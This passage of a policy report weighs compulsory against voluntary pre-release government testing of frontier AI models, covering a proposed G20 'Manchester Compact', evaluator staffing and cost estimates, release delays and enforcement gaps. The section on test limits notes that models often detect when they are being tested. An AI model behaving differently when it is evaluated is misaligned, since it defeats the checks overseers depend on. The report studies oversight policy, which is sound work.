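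The president could make testing a condition of federal contracts without a new testing law. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed that companies complete an evaluation and get a "greenlight for release" before they could win such contracts.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester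 Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

"Independent checks" could mean tests by AISI before release, or only checks by an auditor the company hires. Even if the compact asked for government tests, G20 agreements aren't normally legally binding. AISI will therefore probably need companies' consent to test their models through most of 2027, and perhaps longer.

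There is a decent argument for Burnham's order of events. A British law couldn't have got AISI access to Mythos 5.1, whereas an agreement that included the United States might stop the White House from repeating its September request. But the G20 also includes China, and its members may agree only on something vague. Parliament could prepare a law on models sold in Britain during the talks, as a fallback in case they failed.

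### How many evaluators a compulsory scheme would need

A compulsory scheme would need enough people to test every covered model on time. A rough estimate is

evaluators = (releases per year × people per test × weeks per test) ÷ testing weeks per person per year.

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. According to the tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading lab's releases was 49 days in early 2026. At that rate, five labs would make about 37 releases a year. If each test takes four weeks, as METR's test of GPT-5 did, and needs 20 people (four for each of the five kinds of risk in ARI's plan), testing every release would take 37 × 20 × 4, or 2,960, person-weeks a year. An evaluator who works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them building new tests has 22 weeks left for testing, so the agency would need about 135 evaluators.

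The answer changes enormously with the assumptions:

| Scheme | Models per year | People per test | Weeks per test | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major new models only, quick test | 15 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| Every frontier release | 37 | 20 | 4 | 135 |
| Releases, large updates and models used internally | 75 | 25 | 6 | 511 |

If each evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, the middle scheme would cost $54 million. CAISI's budget is $10 million according to the Associated Press, or $15 million according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank memo that favours compulsory vetting. Even the higher figure would pay for only 37 evaluators. The $100 million in the House draft would pay for 250, enough for the middle scheme but not the largest.

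Hiring may be harder than finding the money. Khan expects the main constraint to be the cost of experts whom AI companies also want, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. The government's recent staffing record is also discouraging. Frazier and Rozenshtein noted that CISA lost about a third of its staff, around 1,000 people, before planning to hire some 300.

The agency's workload would also vary. In the middle scheme, an average of just under three tests are in progress at a time. If launches came at random, an agency with three teams would have more than three models to test about a third of the time. With five teams, it would be overloaded about 7% of the time. These figures are probably too low, because competitors often release models within days of each other. Under OpenAI's plan, some of the models waiting to be tested would go on sale without a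 completed test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded that the government must keep its own experts but "probably cannot sustain the throughput" of examining everything continuously. It would therefore let accredited private firms take over some of the work once enough of them exist. Khan thinks the government could do the testing itself because there are so few developers. On these estimates, the government could manage alone if the law covered only public releases, but would probably need the private firms if it also covered internal models and frequent updates.

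### What a legal duty would add

The main argument for compulsory testing is that a company can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that the companies' promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". So far, few large American developers have openly refused a test. Supporters of the voluntary system can reasonably reply that it achieves most of what a law would, without the legal burden.

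The record of voluntary testing comes from a period when testing was a small burden on companies and refusing might have had serious consequences for them. A voluntary scheme is least reliable when a developer expects a bad result and a competitor is about to launch, which is also when a test matters most. And if companies take part mainly because they worry about export controls, their cooperation could end when an administration loses interest.

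A law could protect developers too. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Only a few cases are public, so "regularly" may be too strong, but developers cannot look up the criteria. The framework that companies accepted in August was still unpublished more than two months later. Officials who act in secret can favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and outsiders may never find out.

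Opponents of compulsory testing worry about the same officials. A legal power to block models would be much more useful to a vindictive administration than a request. The risk of abuse depends on how Congress writes the law. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick route to court would make abuse harder, but secret testing by an intelligence agency would provide no such protection. Warner's bill guards poorly against abuse because section 3(c) would give the NSA a model's weights without limiting what the agency could do with them, even though the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

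### Delay, cost and smaller companies

A compulsory test could slow releases. Warner's 21 days are about 43% of the 49-day gap between a leading lab's releases. But the delay would usually be shorter than 21 days, because a company can finish its own tests, write its documentation and prepare its servers while officials work. The delay would be worst for small updates that are ready within days. To address this, OpenAI asks in its plan for clear thresholds that determine when a new version needs another test, and any workable law would need something similar.

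Whether compulsory testing favours large firms depends on which firms must comply and who pays. On the assumptions above, a test in the middle scheme costs about $1.5 million. For a company that spends $100 million a year on training, ARI's minimum, one test a year would cost 1.5% of that. A company that spends $10 billion and releases seven models would pay about 0.1%. The burden is proportionally heavier for the smaller company, but probably wouldn't keep it out of the market.

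Delay and legal uncertainty might hurt a start-up more, since it may have only one product and no team of lobbyists. Khan compares the test to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. The government could remove the expense by paying for the tests itself. Stopping the largest developers from shaping the tests would be harder, because they have most of the expertise. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods for measuring self-improving AI together with the companies it would be measuring.

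### Models the law would miss

A US law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that publishes its weights from China. Warner's bill covers anyone who introduces a model into "interstate or foreign commerce", which might legally include such a company, but the Attorney General would struggle to collect the fine. Opponents conclude that compulsory testing would slow American companies while their rivals carried on.

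The likely delay of three weeks is small compared with the American lead, which AISI estimated at four to seven months for hacking. A company also wouldn't lose three weeks of progress, since it could keep developing its next model during the test.

A law could cover American open-weight models, which the August framework does not cover. Cantwell's principles call for NIST's standards to address open-source models. Even under a strict law, officials would test foreign open models only after release, as CAISI does now, so defenders would still need other ways to prepare.

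### Tests that miss the danger

A law that requires testing can't ensure that the tests are good. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing methods. One limit is that models often detect when they are being tested. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI, both of which OpenAI's plan would require companies to assess.

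These are good reasons not to treat a pass as proof of safety. If a law let a developer use its pass as a defence in court, weak tests could leave the public worse off than no tests. ARI and Anthropic both reject that kind of immunity. ARI also proposes that examiners inspect a company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does when it supervises large banks, and keep examining models after release.

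The weakness of current tests is a better argument against relying on a single pass mark than against requiring developers to give testers access. Tests of hacking ability already produce useful results, and testers will miss less if they can read a model's full reasoning and test it again after release. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer decides whether to allow either.
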